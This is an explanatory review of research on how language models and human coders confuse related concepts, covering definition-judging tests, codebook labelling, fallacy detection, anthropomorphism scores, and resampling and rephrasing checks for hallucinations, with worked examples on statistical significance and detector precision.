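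### Correct definitions that models reject

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* used more recent models, but asked them to judge definitions instead of applying them. The study took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for the vocabulary of software and systems engineering and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing words with similar ones. The models then had to decide whether each definition was correct:

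| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 33% | 90% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16% | 96% | 56% |

A model that rejected every definition would average 50 percent, so the high figures in the middle column are less impressive than they look. Claude Opus 4.6 provides the best support for the claim that models recognise words in the wrong context. It rejected 83 percent of the definitions with replaced words, 48 percent of those with a missing phrase, and 25 percent of the correct ones.

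The low acceptance rates may be due to a term missing from the prompt rather than poor understanding. The prompt printed in the paper contains the question "Is this technical definition correct?" and a place for the definition, but none for the term it defines. If the models were given only that, they had to guess the term first. For example, one of the correct definitions describes a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained. A model can't really judge this definition without being told that the term is "hyperparameter". Even with the term, an expert might object that the definition is too narrow, since other kinds of model have hyperparameters too.

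That objection would mean judging a stipulated definition by the word's more general meaning, and GPT-5.2 may often have done something similar. The researchers sampled 50 correct definitions that it had rejected with reasoning on, and found its criticism coherent and accurate but too strict in 62 percent of cases. The models weren't told to treat the standard as the authority, so these rejections don't show that they would disobey such an instruction.

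Models sometimes accepted a false definition and gave an explanation that was accurate about the familiar concept but not about the definition they were shown. In the standard, standby redundancy means keeping spare elements switched off until a failure occurs "in a primary element". The false version left out those last four words. GPT-5.2 accepted it, but its explanation described a failure of the primary element, restoring the missing condition from its own knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with a definition of demand paging that omitted where the pages go.

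### When the variable is not the one named

Researchers usually check a model's labels by comparing them with labels from trained people. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that agreement shows only that the model is a reliable coder. Showing that the labels capture the intended concept, which is called construct validity, requires separate evidence, because a model can agree with people by using a feature of the text that merely tends to accompany the concept.

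The difference matters most when the overlooked part of a definition affects the result. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith simulated a study in which peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome and violent ones strongly lowered it. A "protest" variable that mixes the two can't be used to estimate the effect of peaceful protest, however careful the statistical analysis.

A hand-labelled sample can correct some errors of this kind. If a model labels 40 percent of all articles as protests, and also 40 percent of a random sample in which human coders label only 30 percent, the researcher can subtract the 10-point difference from the overall figure. In the ACLED example, this would correct the overall count even though the model used the everyday concept. But the correction works only if the human coders apply the intended definition. When Halterman and Keith simulated a codebook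 that did not mention violence, both the human coders and the model mixed the two kinds of protest, and the estimate stayed biased. With a more accurate model, the estimates clustered more tightly around the wrong value.

Researchers are more likely to leave such gaps in a definition when a model does the labelling, because it will produce plausible labels from the word alone. Halterman and Keith list several published studies that gave models little or no definition, including an earlier one of their own that asked whether police had failed to "intervene" but did not define the word.

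Pita describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes designed by sociologists. For ten of the codes, the errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed. For low educational ambition, these errors were large enough to reverse the relationship in the data. A conventional classifier trained on the hand-labelled interviews had errors of this kind for only one code, so the interviews did contain the information needed to label them. Ashwin and colleagues did not establish why the models made these errors, and substituting a different concept for the defined one is only one possible explanation.

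### Human coders import familiar meanings too

Human coders also apply their own idea of a protest when they label texts, and some of the errors counted against a model are mistakes in the human labels. When Halterman and Keith checked samples of Mistral-7B's answers by hand, they judged the human label wrong for 4 percent of the Pakistan reports, 8 percent of the manifesto sentences and 10 percent of the US protest reports. Mishra and colleagues found 40 texts in the US training data that appeared more than once with conflicting labels.

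People and models can share a misconception. Pita cites a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged from transcripts whether speed daters were attracted to each other. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both took negative wording as a sign of rejection, though in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. High agreement between a model and human coders therefore doesn't prove that either is using the stated concept.

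In the available comparisons, trained people still do better than models when a concept is technical. One example is "authority", a category in moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic types. According to Pita, the best human annotator reached an F1 of 0.67 against the other coders on this category, and the best language model reached 0.25. In another study, a model applied the label 96 percent more often than people did, and 38 percent less often once the prompt contained worked examples. But people may have agreed partly because they share an everyday idea of authority, so the gap in F1 may overstate how much more closely they followed the theory than the model did.

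Human coders also have the advantage that they ask questions. A coder who meets an unclear case in a pilot round may ask whether strikes count, and the researcher then has to improve the codebook. In the set-ups that Halterman and Keith criticise, a model just returns a label. None of these studies gave people the shuffled codebook or the elephant rule, so it is unknown how much better than models people would do on those tests.

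Pita proposes making models answer for each part of a definition separately, quote the text as evidence for each answer, and combine the answers by an explicit rule. For ACLED's "protest", the questions would be whether at least three people took part, whether they gathered in public and in person, and whether any of them used violence. If a model answered no to the last question but quoted a line about smashed windows, a reader could see a mistake that the label "protest" alone would hide. Pita has so far only outlined the method. Part of the problem would also remain, because "violence" has a familiar meaning too, and the codebook would still have to specify whether breaking a window counts.

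## Can conflation be found by reading a single text?

People who receive a press release or summary usually can't question the model that wrote it. They have one finished text, and sometimes the source or definition it should match. Researchers have developed checks that grade a text's causal claims, look for fallacies, or measure how human it makes software sound. None of these checks targets conflation itself. The substitution test does, but a person has to carry out most of it.

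### Comparing causal claims with the source

A reader who has the source can grade how strong a causal claim it makes, grade the matching claim in the output, and flag the output if its grade is higher. The four grades that Carro and colleagues gave to headlines come from the study by Yu and colleagues (2020) that found causal exaggeration in 22 percent of press releases. Here are the grades with constructed examples about the software tool that had no effect on growth:

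| Type | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | None | "Is this the tool your firm has been waiting for?" |
| Correlational | "linked to", "associated with", "predictor" | "Adoption is linked to growth" |
| Conditional causal | "may" or "might" with a causal verb | "The tool might increase growth" |
| Direct causal | "leads to", "drives", "results in" | "The tool leads to growth" |

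The growth figures support only a correlational claim, so the last two examples are steps up.

Carro and colleagues graded by hand, so their results give no error rate for a program. A program that searched for typical wording would produce both false positives and false negatives. "Increase" is on the list of direct causal cues, but "sales increased after the launch" only describes a change over time. Carro and colleagues classify the headline "Googling 'Wart'? Georgia's Biology Teachers Might Hold the Answer!" as making no claim, although it hints that the teachers explain the searches. The program would also miss advice such as "small firms should buy the tool" unless it treated every recommendation as a causal claim.

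The comparison also misses any unsupported causal claim that the writer copied from the source. And it would wrongly flag a summary saying that a drug "reduced" strokes if the report of a good randomised trial cautiously said that the drug "was associated with" fewer strokes. Grading the study's design instead of its wording would solve both problems, but then the reader has to know what each design can establish.

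The same approach works for other distinctions between a weaker and a stronger claim. For example, a text can claim that a result holds for the patients in one trial or for patients in general, or that a system can attack when told to or tends to attack on its own. The approach doesn't work for the clinic passage, because neither of its two quantities is a weaker version of the other.

### Asking a model to find fallacies

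A fallacy detection program reads a text without needing a source and reports whether the reasoning is faulty, where the fault is and what kind of fallacy it is. The kinds most relevant to conflation are equivocation and false cause, which includes treating a correlation as a cause.

Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, gave models all three parts of this task. They labelled 200 texts from online discussions, quizzes and political debates, and 137 of these contained at least one fallacy. Models had to mark the faulty sentences and choose from a list of fallacies. Four people did the same for 20 of the texts. These were the F1 scores:

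| | Fallacy or no fallacy | Exact type of fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.435 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5, the best of 13 models | 0.627 | 0.138 |
| People, on 20 texts | 0.749 | 0.186 |

The models are long obsolete, but the low human scores still matter. They partly reflect how hard it is to agree on a label. One text contains the argument that a candidate will win the next primary because he won the last one. This could be a false cause, if the two results are unrelated, or an oversimplified cause, if the earlier win helps but other things matter too. Helwe and colleagues accepted either answer, but the four people still rarely matched the reference labels. Scores were even lower when each person's labels were used as the reference for the others.

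Pan and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a simplified version of the task, with one label per text and no need to locate the faulty sentences. It scored a macro-F1 of 49 out of 100 with a single prompt and 53 with a series of prompts. Both sets of results pool 23 types of fallacy, so we can infer little from them about performance on equivocation or false cause in particular.

Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, and they included this definition in the prompt. Taken literally, the definition makes most good scientific reasoning fallacious. A good randomised trial makes its conclusion very likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a model that applied the definition strictly would flag an argument based on that trial as a fallacy.

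### Flagging sound sentences

Models do flag many sound sentences, even without that definition. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, collected 502 posts from a Reddit forum for joke questions about science, such as why meteors always land in craters. They mixed these with 502 sound sentences of similar length from ordinary web pages and asked nine models which contained a fallacy. All nine caught almost all of the jokes but wrongly flagged many of the sound sentences.

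Models that write out their reasoning tended to raise more false alarms than the others. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general. Xu and colleagues suggest that the task primed the models to find fallacies. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

The false alarms are surprising because the two sets of sentences came from such different sources that a model could have done well just by recognising the style of a joke. In a real document, the sound and faulty passages would share a style and subject, so separating them would probably be harder.

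Xu and colleagues also checked whether the models labeled the type of fallacy correctly. On average, the models correctly labeled 67 percent of the posts that contained equivocation, ranging from 51 percent for Llama 3.1 to 89 percent for DeepSeek R1. The average for false cause was 77 percent, but there were probably only 11 such posts, since the individual scores are all multiples of one eleventh. The average was 97 percent for false-cause sentences that a program had generated from a logical template.

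These figures come from lenient scoring, which gave a model credit if the right label appeared anywhere in its answer, even alongside several wrong ones. The equivocations are also mostly jokes. In one, a doctor tells a couple that they are going to have a "sun", and the writer asks how to harness its energy. A model that spots this pun may still miss a technical term changing its meaning halfway through a medical report.

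### Being persuaded by a fallacy

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether fallacies change a model's answers. They used only factual questions that the model answered correctly and still did not get wrong after seeing a false claim with no supporting argument. They then gave the model up to three arguments for the wrong answer, all using the same fallacy, and repeated the question after each one. They counted the model as resisting the fallacy if it never switched to the wrong answer, even if it said it was unsure.

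After three rounds of equivocation, Llama-3.1-405B resisted in 29 percent of cases, GPT-4 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-V3 in 87 percent. False-cause arguments were less persuasive, with Llama-3.1-405B resisting in 86 percent of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 93 percent. All three models are well behind the leading systems of 2026.

The equivocation may not be the only reason the answers changed. The programs that wrote the arguments could also use invented facts, and Shen and colleagues did not test arguments that contained the same invented facts without the fallacy. Invented facts are less likely to explain the gap between the two fallacies for Llama-3.1-405B, because the programs could use them with either fallacy.

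A model that has memorized the right answer can also reject a bad argument without identifying the fallacy. That wouldn't help with a new trial report, where there is no memorized answer to rely on. The results are therefore better evidence of the risk that a passage will mislead the model checking it than of how many conflations the model would find.

### Wording that makes software sound human

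A text that says a model "decides" or "understands" seems a natural place to look for confusion between capability and agency. This is anthropomorphic wording, which gives human characteristics to something that isn't human. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, devised a way to measure it automatically, one sentence at a time:

1. Hide the thing that the sentence is about. "The model struggles with long sentences" becomes "___ struggles with long sentences".
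2. Use RoBERTa, a small language model trained to fill such gaps, to estimate the probability of each possible word.
3. Add up the probabilities of human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", and separately those of non-human pronouns, such as "it".
4. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sums:

A = ln(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun))

For example, if the human pronouns had a total probability of 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10, the score would be ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely. A text's score is the average over all its sentences that mention the thing in question. In a random sample of sentences about software from research papers and news headlines, the average was −3.28, which corresponds to "it" being about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

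Two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. The score therefore generally follows human judgment, which makes it useful for comparing large collections. For example, news headlines scored higher than the abstracts of the research they covered.

The score is much less useful for finding a mistaken claim. It depends on whether the words around the mention of the software would suit a person, so a sentence can score highly while denying that the software has a human trait. One of Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples is the claim that large language models "don't actually think", while one of their low-scoring examples credits AI models with the ability to mimic something cognitive in humans.

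Single verbs are unreliable too. "Achieve" was typical of high-scoring sentences in a broad collection of computer science and statistics papers, but of low-scoring sentences in computational linguistics papers.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used a language model as a judge instead. They asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, had GPT-5.4 count the anthropomorphic phrases in each description, and checked its output by hand.

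The judge followed the criteria that the researchers had used to produce two versions of several articles about AI. In one article, they changed "engines" that "make predictions" to algorithms that companies use to make predictions. In another, they changed a phrase about how models "think" to one about the mechanisms behind them. By these criteria, "the model predicts" and "the model understands" are both anthropomorphic, because each describes the software as doing what the edited articles attribute to people or mechanisms.

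To separate "the model predicts the next word" from a claim that the model "understands", a judge would have to ask whether each verb has a technical meaning that makes its sentence true. "Predicts" does, because it can mean that the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. "Understands" has no agreed technical meaning. It might mean that the model gives relevant answers, can apply a concept to new cases, or is aware of what the words mean.

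"The model understands the question" is harmless loose wording if it only means that the answer was relevant and nothing else in the text depends on it. It becomes a conflation when the text draws a conclusion that needs a stronger meaning of "understands", as in "the model understands medical questions, so it will realise when a patient is in danger". A text can also contain a conflation without any anthropomorphic wording, as in the earlier argument that a system without goals can do no harm.

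Hou and colleagues' main experiment supports treating wording and conflation separately. They asked 815 people in the United States for their views on AI before and after reading a set of articles. For 12 of 13 measures, such as who is responsible for harm and whether people might lose control of AI, the evidence favoured no difference between the anthropomorphic and plain versions of the articles. The result for the remaining measure was inconclusive. Articles warning of disaster did change some views, so the method could detect a change. Repeated exposure over months might still have an effect, and the experiment didn't ask people to draw conclusions about a particular system. But a program that flagged every "thinks" and "decides" would mostly find wording that made little immediate difference to these readers' beliefs.

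### Replacing a term with its definition

The substitution test, which exposed the mistake in the clinic passage, applies to the conclusions that a text draws from its wording. When an argument depends on a single word, the reader replaces every use of that word with one of its definitions, then repeats this with each of the others.

Here is a constructed sentence from a report on a treatment that raised patients' wellbeing by an average of 0.4 points on a 100-point scale:

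> The effect was significant (p = 0.03), so patients will notice a significant improvement.

In statistics, an effect is significant if the data would be surprising without it. The p-value of 0.03 means that if the treatment did nothing, about 3 percent of such trials would still show a difference at least this large. In everyday language, a significant improvement is one that is big enough to matter. Substituting each meaning gives:

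| Meaning of "significant" | Is the premise true? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to appear if the treatment did nothing | Yes | No, because the p-value does not say how large the effect is |
| Large enough for patients to notice | Almost certainly not, at 0.4 points out of 100 | Yes |

The sentence seems reasonable only if "significant" changes its meaning at "so". It is therefore an equivocation as well as a conflation.

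A tiny effect can be statistically significant because the p-value depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the effect. If patients' scores typically vary by about 10 points (a standard deviation of 10), a trial would need roughly 5,900 patients in each group for a 0.4-point gain to give a p-value of 0.03. With 100 patients in each group, the same gain would give a p-value of about 0.78, although patients would notice it no less than in the larger trial.

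The test shows that the argument fails, but it doesn't prove that nobody benefits. If one patient in 50 gained 20 points and the others gained nothing, the average gain would also be 0.4, and that one patient would probably notice. A reader would need the individual results to find out whether anyone benefited.

One of the arguments in Shen and colleagues' collection fails in the same way. Oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, but the argument is that silicon is more abundant, because true abundance "means standing alone, like gold in a vault" and oxygen is trapped in rocks and water. Neither meaning of "abundant" supports this conclusion. If it means making up a large share of the crust's mass, it doesn't matter that the oxygen is trapped. If it means occurring in pure form, the silicon in rocks doesn't count any more than the oxygen does.

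### What the substitution test misses

The reader has to know which idea to replace, and the text may not contain a repeated word that reveals it. The clinic passage applies the same number, 90 percent, to two quantities. The advice to buy the software tool has no such repetition, so the reader first has to state its assumptions.

A text can also use the wrong meaning consistently. For example, a report might give the count of 400 protests, which ignored the codebook's rule about violence. If "protest" means the same thing throughout the report, the argument is internally consistent. A reader who substitutes the codebook's definition can see what the figure is supposed to count, but needs the original news reports to find the mistake.

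Omitted facts cause a similar problem. If the trial report had given the p-value without the gain of 0.4 points, a reader could still see that the conclusion lacked support, but not whether it was false.

The test can also raise false alarms when an argument relies on a fact it doesn't state. In a trial with only 10 patients in each group and the same variation in scores, a gain would have to be about 9 points to reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Someone who knows this can reasonably infer from a significant result that the measured gain was large, but a reader who only compared definitions would call that a conflation. Small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, but that is a separate problem.

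Finally, the test needs definitions that people accept. "Significant" has a standard definition in statistics, but "agency" has several, and only some of them include intelligence. Two careful readers could therefore apply the test to the same sentence and reach different conclusions. No published study appears to have measured how often readers using the test agree, or how many conflations they find.

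### Most alarms can be false

Precision falls as conflations become rarer, so even a fairly good detector can raise mostly false alarms. A detector with a sensitivity (recall) of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent would catch 80 percent of conflations and wrongly flag 10 percent of sound passages. If 5 percent of passages contain a conflation, then in 1,000 passages it would flag 40 of the 50 that contain one and 95 of the 950 that don't. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30 percent, would be correct.

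The general formula is:

precision = sensitivity × b / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, the share of all passages that contain a conflation. The same detector gives very different results as b changes:

| Passages with a conflation | Correct alarms per 1,000 passages | False alarms per 1,000 passages | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
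| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 35% | 280 | 65 | 81% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The 35 percent row matches how often GPT-4o-mini wrote causal headlines for spurious correlations. The last row matches the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, which had equal numbers of faulty and sound sentences. The imagined detector would have an F1 of 0.84 on a similarly balanced benchmark but only 0.43 on documents where 5 percent of passages contain conflation, even though it would be equally good at telling the two kinds of passage apart.

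Raising a detector's specificity helps more than raising its sensitivity. If 5 percent of passages contain a conflation, a detector that found every conflation but flagged 10 percent of sound passages would be right in only 34 percent of its alarms. One that found 80 percent of conflations but flagged only about 4 percent of sound passages would be right half the time. The tendency to flag sound sentences is therefore especially harmful. A model that found every conflation but flagged half of the sound passages would be right in fewer than one alarm in ten.

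An imperfect detector can still save time if a person checks its alarms. At five minutes per passage, applying the substitution test to all 1,000 passages would take about 83 hours, while checking the 135 alarms would take about 11. But this would leave out the ten conflations that the detector missed, which are unlikely to be a random sample. If the detector relies on causal wording, it will tend to miss bad advice, and people who check only its alarms will miss it too.

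## Can repeated questioning reveal a conflation?

A doctor who gets the clinic passage directly from a chatbot can question the chatbot further in two ways, both of which use only its outputs. The first is resampling, which means making the same request again to see whether the mistake returns. This finds answers that change by chance. The second is varied questioning, which finds answers that contradict each other. The doctor asks for a definition of each quantity, an example, a judgement of that example, and an answer in a case where the two quantities are far apart.

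### Resampling and semantic entropy

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) uses this variation to find hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It collects more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they agree with the original. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025) says SelfCheckGPT needs around ten answers. The method assumes that a model will repeat a fact it has learned but make up a different answer each time if it hasn't learned the fact.

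Semantic entropy turns the disagreement into a number. The investigator draws N answers, sorts them into clusters with the same meaning, and calculates:

SE = −Σ p(Cₖ) ln p(Cₖ), where p(Cₖ) = (number of answers in cluster k) / N

Suppose the doctor asks ten times for the chance that a patient with a positive result is infected. If seven answers are 90 percent and three are 15 percent, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Here are some other possible results:

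| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All 15 percent (right) | 0 |
| Seven of 15 percent, three of 90 percent | 0.61 |
| Five of each | 0.69 |
| Ten different figures | 2.30 |
| All 90 percent (wrong) | 0 |

The formula ignores whether answers are correct, so ten identical wrong answers score the same as ten identical right ones. This matters more for conflations than for invented facts. A made-up date will probably vary from one answer to the next, but a model that confuses the test's 90 percent with the patient's chance of infection can copy the same figure from the prompt every time.

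### Wrong answers in a single cluster

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often wrong answers agree, using seven datasets, four models including GPT-5.4, and usually ten answers per question. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose answers all fell in one cluster ranged from 39 percent on a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions to 99 percent on a set of financial texts with easily confused names. Semantic entropy is zero for all such questions. On GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62 across the seven datasets, where 0.5 is chance.

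The clustering may be partly responsible. Pawar and colleagues used a program that converts each answer into a list of numbers, and put answers in the same cluster if their lists were similar enough. When they used a measure based directly on the degree of similarity, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the financial texts rose from 0.49 to 0.75, so the answers differed in some way that the clusters hid. This measure didn't help with GPT-4.1-mini, for which the AUROC was 0.47 on the same texts.

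Such clusters could easily hide a conflation. "90 percent of infected people test positive" and "90 percent of people who test positive are infected" use nearly the same words, so a program that compares overall similarity may put them in the same cluster. It would then repeat the clinic passage's conflation of the doctor's two quantities.

Token probabilities revealed some of the errors that semantic entropy missed. But depending on the dataset, between 21 and 56 percent of the single-cluster hallucinations looked more certain by this measure than a typical sound answer.

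### Familiar words with a local meaning

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) contains the closest test of resampling on conflations. One of its contracts defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the contract, the distributor therefore doesn't have to report a similar name that isn't on the list. A model got this wrong when it was given the reporting clause without the definition, but answered correctly when it was given both.

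In the codebook studies, by contrast, the models had the definition but often used the familiar meaning. The strongest current models seldom do this when the instruction is simple. Wu and Xiao gave three models 1,244 questions in which the prompt assigned a new meaning to a word. GPT-6 Astra used the new meaning 99.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95 percent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used it only 63 percent of the time.

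The problem is harder when the model never receives the definition. Many systems search a long document and give the model only a few passages from it. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, those passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time.

Wu and Xiao's main test used multiple-choice questions with four options. Some questions concerned an invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and others came from commercial contracts. They also used Reddit glossaries and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange, but treated these as exploratory because the sources often allowed more than one answer.

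In the invented vocabulary, they decided in advance which terms would be common words with a new meaning, which would be made-up words, and which would keep their usual meaning. These were the error rates without definitions on the 456 questions that both models answered:

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
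| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models did worse on familiar words with new meanings than on made-up words. We would expect this if the models fell back on a word's usual meaning, since made-up words have none.

### Ten repetitions of the same mistake

Wu and Xiao tested resampling only on DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each of 761 questions about the invented vocabulary, they took one answer with the randomness turned off and then ten with it on. The first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of these, or 40.6 percent, the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times. Taking the most common of the ten answers would have left 142 of the 229 errors in place.

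| Type of term | First answer wrong | Same wrong answer ten times | Most common answer still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 168 of 461 | 74 (44%) | 110 (65%) |
| Made-up word | 40 of 158 | 12 (30%) | 23 (58%) |
| Word with its usual meaning | 21 of 142 | 7 (33%) | 9 (43%) |

Errors on redefined words were more common and also seem to have been more stable. The difference in stability is less certain, because the other two groups had only 61 errors between them.

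These counts limit how strongly agreement can suggest that an answer is right. In the best case for resampling, every correct first answer would also come back ten times out of ten. The redefined words would then have 293 unanimous right answers and 74 unanimous wrong ones, so a fifth of the unanimous answers would be wrong. The share would be higher if some of the right answers varied.

The AUROC figures, from the set of 456 questions, are no better. On redefined words, semantic entropy and simple disagreement both scored 0.56, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.46. The 95 percent intervals for all three include 0.5, so none clearly beat chance. On the other words they scored between 0.60 and 0.72. Stated confidence did best on the made-up words, perhaps because a strange word makes a model less confident while a familiar word with a strange meaning doesn't.

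Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer, did slightly better. Without definitions, its score had an AUROC of about 0.64 to 0.66 on the three sources tested. The score was a better warning when the prompt included a definition drafted from the source, with the AUROC rising to between 0.79 and 0.87.

### Whose definition helps

An obvious follow-up is to ask the model what the term means. Wu and Xiao had DeepSeek V4 Flash write its own definition, without the source, and then answer the question again. Accuracy rose from 69.9 to 70.8 percent, as the new definition fixed 86 errors but turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones. When the model was given the source's definition instead, accuracy was 96.6 percent, with 209 errors fixed and 6 correct answers lost.

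Changes caused by the model's own definition are some evidence of error. An investigator who flagged every answer that changed would have caught at least 86 of the 229 errors, but would also have flagged 79 of the 532 correct answers. At least 52 percent of the flags would be right, compared with 30 percent for flags placed at random. This check could still miss as many as 143 errors, because a model can define "trademark" in the usual way and apply that definition consistently to the contract, which leaves its wrong answer unchanged.

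Errors on contract questions were harder to fix. On 1,500 such questions, supplying the contract's definition fixed 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors and created 83 new ones. Sometimes the definition is not enough. For example, one question depended on an exhibit removed from the published contract.

Models drafted the answer keys for all these questions, and a wrong key could make a right answer repeated ten times look like a stable error. Two models checked 20 questions from each source. Both supported the key for 18 of the questions on the invented vocabulary, 13 on contracts, 5 on the exchange and 3 on Reddit. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions, most of which the two models had disagreed about, and found that 14 were invalid or impossible to answer from the source.

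Bad answer keys probably explain few of the errors on the invented vocabulary. When given the source's definition, DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with the key on 209 of its 229 earlier errors. Even if bad keys caused the other 20, they would explain at most 20 of the 93 repeated errors. The contract results call for more caution.

Most of these stable errors don't suggest that the model can't draw the distinction. GPT-5.6 Terra lacked a fact about the contract, and once it had the definition, it could tell the listed trademarks from the unlisted ones. Its mistaken answer is still a merged text, because it replaces the contract's concept with the everyday one, but even ten identical mistakes don't show whether the model can separate the two.

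### Rephrasing the question

A small change to the prompt can change an answer that stays the same when the question is simply repeated. Joo and colleagues asked an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, about 2,000 factual questions, then asked them again with the beginning of the answer already written, such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Across four such phrases, 83 to 90 percent of the right answers stayed the same, compared with 33 to 48 percent of the wrong ones. Phrases expressing certainty and phrases expressing doubt had similar effects.

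A changed answer was therefore a useful warning, but the model also repeated many of its wrong answers. On one of the two question sets, it first got about 650 of 1,000 questions wrong. After "It must be", roughly 215 of those wrong answers and 285 right ones stayed the same, so more than 40 percent of the unchanged answers were wrong. A newer model would make fewer errors, but it might also repeat a larger share of them.

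*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reworded the question. Asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", the model answered no and said that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13. It answered no on the next two attempts as well, though one replaced 13 with 19. But it answered yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" and "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" The number is prime, so slightly rewording the question exposed an error that repeating it did not.

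In their method, a model writes several rephrasings of the question, and another prompt removes any that don't mean the same as the original. The score is the share of the new question-and-answer pairs that disagree with the original pair. The method compares pairs rather than answers alone because "no" to one question can mean the same as "yes" to another.

With an optional check by another model, the approach reached AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.970 on two sets of yes-or-no questions. One set was easier than it sounds because every number in it was prime, so a model that answered yes to all the rephrased questions would have looked like a perfect detector.

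Rephrasing should help when a conflation depends on a particular word. A model that reads "significant" as "large" in one sentence may do better if the question refers to a result that would be surprising if the treatment did nothing. But the filter for equivalent questions has a weakness. Consider these two:

> What share of infected people test positive?

> What share of people who test positive are infected?

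A model that conflates the quantities may treat the second question as a paraphrase of the first, answer 90 percent to both, and get a perfect score for consistency. The check works only if the model that runs it already distinguishes the quantities and so will not treat the questions as equivalent. But the investigator is using the check to find out whether the model lacks that distinction.

### Asking for an example and a judgement

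In the best-known study of varied questioning, Mancoridis and colleagues found that models defined concepts well but often failed to apply them. They called this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of legend.

They also tested whether a model's answers are consistent. The model first produced an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a pair of words that form a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme). In a separate session, the same model judged whether the result was an example. The score is the share of contradictions, doubled so that random guessing would score 1. Scores ran from 0.02 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which correspond to contradictions in about 1% and 32% of cases.

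A major advantage of this procedure is that nobody needs to know the right answer. But a low score can mean either that the model has the concept or that it consistently uses a wrong one. A model that uses "slant rhyme" to mean exact rhyme will give "cat" and "hat" as an example, confirm that they are a slant rhyme, and score a perfect 0.

A high score is ambiguous too, because a model can recognise a distinction and still fail to follow it when writing. GPT-4o recognised that its supposed ABAB poem did not rhyme, so it could tell rhyming lines from others even though it had failed to write them.

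A further test began with exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions for each, answered them, and graded its own answers in a new session. It also wrote slightly wrong answers, to catch a grader that approved everything. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31 of 100 cases, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. O3-mini, which hardly ever contradicted itself about examples, scored 0.66 here.

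Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be mistaken whenever the two conflict. One of their examples shows that a conflict reveals little about where the mistake is. A Claude model wrote a question about two people, in which the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It answered that the two people are third cousins, then graded this answer as wrong. The answer is right, since their great-grandfathers were brothers, so the model's mistake was in the grading. That mistake might reflect a muddled concept of a third cousin, but it might also be a slip in counting generations.

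### Criticism of the Potemkin study

An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the study's assumption that people who can define a concept can nearly always apply it. Students memorise definitions to pass exams, and many people can give examples of a concept they couldn't define. The study had no human participants to compare with the models, so it can't show that the gap between defining and applying is unique to machines. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, but this hasn't been tested either.

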